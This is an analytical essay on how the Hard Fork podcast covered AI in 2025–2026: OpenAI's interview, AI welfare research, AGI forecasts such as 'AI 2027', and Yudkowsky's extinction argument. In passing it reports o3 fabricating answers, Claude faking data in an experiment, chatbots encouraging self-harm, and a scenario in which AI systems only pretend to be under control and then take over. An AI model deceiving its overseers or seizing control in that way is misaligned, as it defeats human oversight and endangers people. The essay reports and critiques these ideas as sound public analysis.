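Altman had recently written that the "takeoff" toward superintelligence had started. Asked if OpenAI had secretly built a superintelligence, he said no, but that he thought many years of extreme progress were "pretty much on lock." Lightcap looked forward to one-person companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

Some of their answers were easy to check. One of the hosts complained that o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, lied more than its predecessors. Altman conceded that the problem had become "a little bit worse" since o1 and promised that the next version would be much better. But in OpenAI's own tests, o3 made things up about twice as often as o1 on one set of questions about people. Altman and Lightcap also dismissed Mark Zuckerberg's attempts to hire their researchers. Within days, news emerged that Meta had hired at least four of them, including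 one who had helped build o1.

The sharpest disagreement was between Lightcap and Amodei, who wasn't there. Amodei had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. "We have no evidence of this," Lightcap said, and he hoped that Amodei, as a scientist, would take an evidence-based approach. He said OpenAI worked with "every business under the sun" and had yet to see companies replace their entry-level staff wholesale. He compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which he called probably the greatest job displacer of the 20th century, and said it would have been silly to fret about Excel in advance.

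The hosts replied that listeners had written in to say they were junior coders who had just lost their jobs. Altman said that some whole categories of work might disappear, probably faster than in earlier technological shifts, and that this would be extremely painful for the people in them. But he argued that people always want more, and said some companies that had expected to need fewer programmers now wanted more because each could produce so much more. He thought that society has too much inertia to lose half of any kind of job in a few years, and that young people would do best because they were the most fluent with the tools.

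Lightcap then said the workers companies really worried about were those who had done routine work the same way for 30 years. This is hardly reassuring, because it moves the threat from one group to another. The hosts could have asked how many such workers there were, but they went on to regulation.

Both companies have a commercial interest in what they say about jobs. OpenAI sells AI to employers, who don't want to hear that they are about to cause mass unemployment. Anthropic sells to them too, and predicting that its product could do half of all junior office work also helps advertise it. Lightcap was well placed to know what his customers were doing that June, but Amodei's forecast was about the next five years, so Lightcap's lack of evidence does little to refute it. A few listeners' letters aren't enough to settle the question either.

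Roose then asked Altman why he had become less supportive of regulation. In 2023 Altman had told Congress that AI needed more regulation, but two years later he wanted light regulation and had supported a federal law that would override state AI rules. Altman said that different rules in every state would be a mess. He also said he had become something like "jaded" about whether policymakers could keep up. If they spent three years writing a detailed law, he said, the technology would have moved on. He still wanted a framework for the really risky capabilities, as long as it could adapt.

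His worry about slow laws is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why states should have to stop regulating before Congress has written a law. OpenAI would have benefited from the gap in regulation. A week later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the Republican budget bill.

The hosts were more persistent about ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, some of whom had come to believe they were having mystical experiences. One host suggested warning these users that they were not talking to God. Altman said the model already told people such things, but OpenAI hadn't figured out how to get a warning through to someone on the edge of a psychotic break. He and Lightcap also stressed that ChatGPT helps people, such as a man in Costa Rica who wept as he described how it had saved his marriage. Although Altman had said the takeoff had begun, nobody in the interview asked how OpenAI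 planned to control a superintelligence. A year earlier, Newton had been alarmed when the company disbanded the team working on that problem.

#### The apology and Newton's reading

That night Altman emailed to apologize. The hosts said on Hard Fork that he had called himself "such an asshole," and Newton wrote that he accepted the apology. After the board fired Altman in 2023, Newton wrote, people often said that he told others what they wanted to hear, but now he was happy to confront his interviewers in public. Newton concluded that "the only rules he is playing by these days are his own," whereas the old nonprofit board had made him play by other people's.

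The early entrance is weak evidence for Newton's conclusion. He had invited Altman to troll him, and a joke that went wrong would explain most of what happened that evening. Newton probably found his conclusion convincing because it fit other things he knew about OpenAI, but the incident adds little to that evidence. He may also have been biased, since his boyfriend worked at Anthropic and Newton himself had a record of criticizing Altman.

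### Kyle Fish and AI welfare

AI welfare, or model welfare, is the question of whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what people owe them if they do. In mid-September 2024, Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to work on it full time, as Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* first reported. He was the first full-time AI welfare employee at a major AI company, according to 80,000 Hours.

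Roose wrote a Times column about Fish in April 2025. As Ingram summarizes it in *What should we do if an AI becomes conscious?*, Fish told Roose that he worked on two questions: whether Claude or other AI systems could become conscious in the near future, and what Anthropic should do if they did. Fish put the chance that Claude or another current system was already conscious at about 15%. This was one informed person's judgment, since no experiment produces such a number. It is mainly useful for showing that Fish thought consciousness unlikely, but too likely to ignore.

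Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Roose that it was reasonable to study AI welfare, given how capable the models were becoming. He also explained why it was hard to test whether they have feelings. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about feelings, so a model can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any. Its developers can then reward it for denying that it has feelings or for speculating about them. When Claude 4 told Scientific American that it was "genuinely uncertain" whether it was conscious, the reply could have reflected an inner life, its training data or what Anthropic had rewarded. Fish hoped to get around this by studying the model's internal workings and which tasks it chose or avoided.

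Roose concluded that studying AI welfare was fine as long as it didn't take resources from keeping humans safe. He favored being polite to chatbots as a hedge, but said he was more worried about people.

The column annoyed some readers. Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at The Wall Street Journal, called such stories "a form of uncritical advertising for AI companies," according to Axios' *Coming up* (2025). Brookings described the interview as sympathetic and said it had given Anthropic's effort a significant boost. The timing supports both views, since Anthropic announced its model welfare program the same week. Publicly asking whether a product is conscious also tells customers that it is advanced. But if Anthropic took the possibility seriously, it would have to ask whether it may train, copy and sell Claude as it does, which is an awkward question for a business to raise in public.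 Anthropic also said it was deeply uncertain about many of these questions.

That August, Anthropic let Claude end conversations that caused it "apparent distress." Lawfare published an argument that this was a moral mistake even on Anthropic's own terms. If each conversation is a separate instance of Claude with its own interests, ending the conversation might end the instance, so even a simple precaution can be a bad one when nobody knows what, if anything, it protects.

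#### Jeff Sebo on Hard Fork

There is little sign that Hard Fork covered AI welfare in 2025. The subject didn't come up in the interviews with Hassabis or with Altman and Lightcap. When the hosts devoted a long interview to it on July 10, 2026, they mentioned no earlier episode about it, though they may have discussed it briefly before then.

The guest was Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who directs its Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. He was more independent than Fish, but Fish had co-written Sebo's 2024 report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, and Anthropic had supported an early project behind it.

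StationLM's *Do Social Media Bans Work?* (2026) records that Sebo explained to listeners the difference between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness, which Roose's column had not done. A system has access consciousness if it can use its internal states for reasoning, reporting and control. It has phenomenal consciousness if it feels like something to be that system. Questions about welfare usually concern phenomenal consciousness, because only a being that feels can suffer. He thought errors in either direction could do harm. People might become attached to chatbots that feel nothing, or they might repeat what they did with animals, building factory farms before accepting that the animals had feelings.

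The interview was prompted by new Anthropic research that had found what the researchers called J-space, a set of internal representations that Claude seemed to use as a workspace. When they asked Claude to count to five while introspecting, it wrote only the numbers, but the words active internally included "fascinating" and "consciousness." In another case, Claude had faked some data, and they found words like "fake" and "manipulation." J-space resembles the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness arises when a mind's specialized parts share selected information through a central space. Newton said the finding had given him chills. Sebo thought it was significant evidence for aspects of access consciousness, but not particularly strong evidence that Claude felt anything.

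He answered the problem of mimicry more fully than Kaplan had. People judge whether an animal is in pain partly by its behavior, but they also know that it has nerves for detecting injury and that it evolved under conditions in which pain would have helped it survive. Sebo and his colleagues wanted to judge AI the same way, by considering a model's behavior, its internal workings and how training shaped it. He admitted that this could only reduce the uncertainty. He replied to the objection that consciousness needs a body by saying that this was one theory among several, and that people would have to decide how to treat AI before anyone knew which theory was right.

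One of the hosts, apparently Roose, then returned to the reservation from the 2025 column and asked why anyone should spend effort on an AI's feelings when it doesn't need to be conscious to help make a bioweapon or carry out a cyberattack. This is a serious objection, because such an attack would certainly harm people, while models may not be capable of being harmed at all. Sebo replied that he wanted more safety work too, and that society can divide its labor, as it already does between global health and animal welfare. That answer works for society as a whole, but researchers inside a company do compete for computing power and attention, and it would be fair to ask Anthropic how it divides them. Still, it is hard to believe that safety work lost much to Fish's original one-person job.

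Roose said that Anthropic was careful not to make strong claims about consciousness in its publications, but that when its people talked about using Claude every day, "they absolutely think Claude is conscious," or at least weakly so. If he is right, the company's public caution understates what some of its staff believe. Their belief would still be weak evidence that Claude is conscious, since they spend their days with a system that is very good at sounding like a person.

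## The argument over AGI timelines and the hosts' own position

Roose's own date for AGI was closer to Amodei's than to Hassabis's. In his March 2025 Times article *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) predicted that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 but possibly by the end of 2025. He expected people to argue about whether it was "real" AGI, but thought the argument mostly wouldn't matter.

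Roose's forecast is about what companies will say. A company could announce AGI without having built anything most researchers would accept as AGI, so he and the skeptics could both be right. It is harder to predict how capable the systems will be and how quickly they will change everything else, and guests on Hard Fork that spring gave nearly opposite answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came on the show on March 28 to discuss *The Scaling Era*, his book of interviews about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo followed two weeks later, and Arvind Narayanan a week after him.

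### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, ran the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley. He had just published "AI 2027," a detailed story about the next few years of AI, with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In the April 11 Hard Fork episode, *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), he said they wrote a story because it forced them to fit all their predictions together.

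The story depends on AI taking over AI research. The company first builds superhuman coders, agents that can do the work of the best engineers. They lack what Kokotajlo called research taste, the judgment to pick experiments worth running, and they may not cooperate well in groups of thousands. People still direct the research, but the agents quickly turn their instructions into working code, which helps the company train the missing skills into the next systems. About six months later, in mid-2027, AI can come up with hypotheses, test them and build better AI on its own.

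From then on, algorithms improve about 25 times as fast as before, so a year's progress takes about two weeks. The supply of chips grows no faster than it otherwise would. In the second half of 2027 the AI researchers find several new paradigms, and by the end of the year they have produced superintelligence.

Kokotajlo was less certain than the title suggests. When a host asked what he thought was "very likely," he objected to the phrase and put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 50%. That is only the first step in the story, so the whole story must be less likely than that to happen on schedule. He also said progress after that step could take about five years, five times slower than in the story, or about two months, five times faster.

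His best evidence was a set of tests by METR, an AI evaluation group, which gives AI agents and human researchers the same equipment and about eight hours to make progress on a research problem. If the trend continued, he expected AI to manage such tasks on its own within a year or two. The tests support the first step reasonably well, but they support the 25-fold speedup much more weakly, since that figure came from the team's rough calculations. Even very clever AI researchers would need chips to run their experiments, and neither host asked whether a chip shortage would slow them down.

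The hosts asked whether President Trump's new tariffs had changed the forecast. Kokotajlo guessed that if the tariffs made computing power 30% more expensive, research might slow by 15%, which would delay his milestones by a few months.

"AI 2027" has two endings. The team first wrote the one they thought most probable. In it, the US and China race, and AI systems that only pretend to be under control take over. The team found this depressing, so they added an ending in which the leading company slows down for a few months and gets its AI to adopt the goals it was meant to have. Even then, a committee of chief executives and the president controls an army of superintelligences. Kokotajlo wanted something more democratic and feared that in reality one person might end up in charge.

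Roose had covered the scenario in the Times the week before, and he told Kokotajlo that one prominent AI researcher had taken it for an April Fools' joke. "Go write your own damn scenario then," Kokotajlo replied. He argued that any honest story about superintelligence would sound outlandish, and that a story that didn't would have to assume AI progress was about to stop. He thought it might stop but probably wouldn't. This is a good answer to people who dismiss the scenario because of how it sounds. But detail can make a story seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail is another thing that could turn out wrong.

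The hosts then read Kokotajlo an email from David Autor, an economist at MIT, who thought language models had one important part of human intelligence and lacked others. Autor wrote that improving that part wouldn't supply the rest, any more than "swimming faster and faster allows you to fly." Kokotajlo agreed, and said this was why his story had several paradigm shifts after the first superhuman coder. Autor, like Kokotajlo, believed humanity would eventually reach AGI. They mainly disagreed about whether AI could find the missing parts within months, which nobody had data on.

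Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued that the scenario might help bring about the future it warned against. Kokotajlo said he was "quite worried about that as well." Sam Altman had once publicly credited Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings with speeding up AGI by getting people interested in it. Kokotajlo was gambling that if he told everyone what he expected, enough of them would react sensibly. He was tired of the alternative of keeping quiet and hoping that the right people made the right decisions in private.

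### Why adoption might be slow

Roose said a friend had called the Kokotajlo interview "a real bummer." Newton added that listeners had been asking for weeks, if not months, for someone more skeptical. The hosts interviewed Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, in Hard Fork's April 18 episode, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT* (2025). He had just published a long essay with Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on *AI Snake Oil*.

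Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool people can control, not a new species, and that it will take decades to transform society. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In slides about the essay, Narayanan separates four stages of a technology's development. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. A few people start using the products, and everyone else adapts to them later. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without the later stages speeding up much.

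One of the hosts thought AI was already spreading very fast, since ChatGPT had about 500 million users after less than three years and 40% of American adults used generative AI. Narayanan didn't dispute the 40% figure, but said it combined people who relied on AI at work with people who asked ChatGPT for a limerick once a week. The study behind that figure put use at roughly one hour per work week and the productivity gain at a fraction of a percentage point. Narayanan said that by that measure, AI was spreading no faster than the personal computer had.

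That was a strong answer for chatbots in early 2025. It works less well for agents, because an agent can work all night while its user sleeps, and hours of human use wouldn't measure most of what it did.

Narayanan's disagreement with Kokotajlo was narrower than the episode's title suggests. He accepted that AI was improving rapidly and could speed up its own development. But he distinguished capability from power, which he said was "not just a property of the AI system itself." Power also depends on what people let the system do, and he thought they could choose not to hand over control. An AI company could use its own agents for research even if hospitals and law firms adopted AI slowly. Slow adoption therefore can't rule out the first half of "AI 2027," and Narayanan's case depends on people keeping control after that.

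He expected businesses to find unsupervised AI unprofitable, and compared this to the history of car safety. For decades, carmakers treated safety as the driver's problem. They started to compete on it after the public began to hold them responsible. The essay makes a similar point about Waymo, whose robotaxis had a strong safety record, and its rival Cruise, which shut down after a serious accident.

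Roose was unconvinced. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers less time and fewer resources. Narayanan agreed that this was bad and said he wasn't confident that markets would fix it. He thought regulators and journalists would have to keep pushing, and that the companies that deployed AI should share responsibility with those that built it. This weakens his forecast a good deal, because whether people keep control would then depend on a political effort that might fail.

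He also thought much alignment research, which tries to give AI systems human values, started too late. He said that if an AI runs the economy and people's safety depends on whether its values are right, "you've already lost." He preferred simple limits, such as a law against AI owning wealth. Newton agreed that nobody should give ChatGPT an allowance.

The hosts pressed Narayanan on arms races. He and Kapoor saw no straightforward reason to expect countries to race to put AI in charge of important decisions, but they had left out the military. Narayanan admitted this could be the "Achilles heel of the whole framework." The omission is serious because rivalry between the US and China drives both endings of "AI 2027." Roose pointed to export controls and to officials in both countries who already described AI as a contest. Narayanan replied that the countries were racing to develop AI but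 not to hand it consequential decisions. He drew on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that a country benefits more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it.

Narayanan then asked Roose what would happen if companies released models with no safeguards at all. Roose gave what he called the classic safety answer, that someone might use one to make a new pathogen. Narayanan said anyone could already strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and if that led to catastrophe "we would all be dead already." Newton called this "a bit glib." People could fake nude photos long before AI, he said, but AI made it instant, and a future model might do the same for pathogens. Narayanan thought ease of use mattered for bored teenagers with deepfake apps, but not for someone determined to destroy the world. Newton had the better argument, because someone can be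 determined and still lack the skill, and a model that supplied it would do far more than save "three extra clicks."

Narayanan predicted that 2027 would be "pretty much the world we're in today," with people perhaps using AI for five hours of the work week instead of three, though he said the numbers might be off. He expected most cognitive work to change over a decade or two, with people spending much of their time telling AI systems what to do and checking that they did it, just as industrialization replaced most manual labor with jobs that earlier workers wouldn't have recognized as work.

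### Yudkowsky's case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose session at the Curve had impressed Newton, thought the only sensible course was to stop making AI more capable. Hard Fork released its interview with him on September 12, 2025, in the episode *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom*. He had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its president, Nate Soares. The episode notes linked to Roose's Times profile of Yudkowsky, "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down."

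Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Soares gave much of the reasoning a few days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). He said modern AI systems are "grown not crafted." Engineers train a model until it behaves well on the examples they give it, rather than writing its goals into it, so they can't be sure what it will do when it is much more capable. Engineers usually learn by watching things fail, but Soares argued that nobody would get a second try with a superintelligence.

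On Hard Fork, Yudkowsky cited today's chatbots as part of his evidence, because they sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others even though their makers don't want them to. This is good evidence that training is imprecise, but it doesn't establish that AI will cause extinction, since developers have found such failures and corrected many of them. He also has to show that this process would stop working before a superintelligence arrived, which the behavior of current chatbots can't establish.

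An obvious objection to Yudkowsky's plan for an international treaty was that the Trump administration wanted faster AI development and Nvidia was lobbying against limits on chip sales to China. Yudkowsky replied that world leaders had avoided nuclear war partly because they and their families would have died in it, and that leaders could stop AI for the same reason. But the leaders who avoided nuclear war all knew what a nuclear bomb would do, whereas many of today's leaders don't believe that AI will kill them. Yudkowsky thought that ChatGPT's arrival had already shifted opinion, and that a major disaster might shift it further.

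The investor Marc Andreessen had dismissed people like Yudkowsky as an "apocalypse cult." Yudkowsky said in the conversation that such critics had no technical plan for controlling a superintelligence and avoided the technical argument because they would lose it. The lack of a plan is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make extinction certain.

The interview also covered hunger strikes and violent threats against AI companies. Yudkowsky strongly opposed violence, arguing that it couldn't stop AI worldwide and would make a treaty harder to get. He was willing to work with people who opposed AI for other reasons, such as job losses, as long as preventing extinction remained the goal. He advised listeners to ask their representatives for a treaty and to stay away from AI companions.

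Narayanan had warned in April that if people feared superintelligence enough to accept "a world authoritarian government" to prevent it, they would make inequality, surveillance and other harms worse. A treaty doesn't require a world government, but a permanent ban on advanced AI would need inspectors in a great many data centers.

### What Roose and Newton thought

When Newton asked Narayanan how wrong Roose's March column was, Narayanan didn't think it was very wrong. Like Roose, he expected companies to declare AGI within a couple of years, and he agreed that some people weren't paying enough attention. But he didn't think what the companies called AGI would be able to replace workers across the board. He said developers who claimed AI could do a job often had a very narrow idea of what the job involved, and that the people doing it understood it better.

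In his column, Roose favored preparation over a halt. He wanted stronger cybersecurity, rules against the most serious harms and AI lessons in schools, and pointed out that these were good ideas even if AGI never came. His position is much easier to defend than Kokotajlo's schedule or Yudkowsky's certainty. Governments would also have to do much less, but these measures would be badly inadequate if Yudkowsky were right.

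Newton didn't give a date for AGI in either April conversation. He praised Narayanan and Kapoor for accepting that AI was powerful and would keep improving, which he found smarter than much of the skepticism he saw online. That fit his view in December 2024 that AI was "real and dangerous." He also worried more openly than Roose about whether the companies could be trusted. Later in the Kokotajlo episode, the hosts discussed Meta's new Llama 4 model, which had come second on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. Meta had entered a version tuned for chat that the public couldn't download. Newton said his trust in Meta as an AI company had been "dramatically reduced." He connected this to Kokotajlo's forecast, saying that if AI was about to become so powerful, it mattered whether the people building it cheated on tests.

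Roose agreed that Meta's conduct looked bad, but he was more interested in the tests. He said AI companies were "effectively grading their own homework" and that the answers to a test could end up in a model's training data. Neither host asked how this affected Kokotajlo's argument, though he had just cited benchmarks as evidence. METR's tests were more trustworthy than a company's because METR ran them itself, but a model could still do better on tests than in ordinary work.

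Some professional critics were harsher than the listeners who wrote in asking for more skepticism. Later that month, Christopher Mims likened Roose's column on AI welfare to advertising for AI companies. Gary Marcus had already accused both hosts of overstating what AI could do. Roose had anticipated the charge in his March column, where he granted that AI executives stood to profit from hype but noted that independent experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had similar concerns.

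One of the hosts offered another defense while talking to Narayanan. In 1940, Scientific American ran an article about atomic bombs titled "Don't Worry, It Can't Happen." The host feared that people who kept hearing that AI was overhyped would get a similar shock. Narayanan blamed some of the disbelief on the hype itself, because people who are disappointed by an oversold product tend to dismiss the whole technology. The atomic bomb is a convenient example, since many other predicted breakthroughs never came. Still, Hard Fork interviewed Narayanan at length a week after Kokotajlo's appearance, and the hosts were skeptical about Llama 4. The criticism fits better where they relied on insiders' beliefs about the future, which listeners could not check.

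### The argument in 2026

In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said AGI could arrive by 2029. He returned to Hard Fork the next year to debate Kapoor at the show's second live event, at San Francisco's Yerba Buena Center for the Arts. According to Hard Fork (2026), which released the recording on June 19, Kapoor still expected AI to spread like a normal technology, while Kokotajlo thought an unprecedented acceleration was imminent.

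Kokotajlo's team also published a scenario for what they thought should happen, "AI 2040: Plan A." As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and spreading its power more widely. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, which is far from what Narayanan considers normal.

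In August 2026, Roose and Newton left the Times. They announced a new show with NPR, *Machine Gods*, and called their approach "AI realism." They said they had resisted being "doomer journalists." That fairly describes their 2025 interviews, in which they took the risk of catastrophe seriously without adopting Yudkowsky's conclusion. But Kokotajlo and Kapoor could both call themselves realists, so the label doesn't make clear what the hosts expect to happen.
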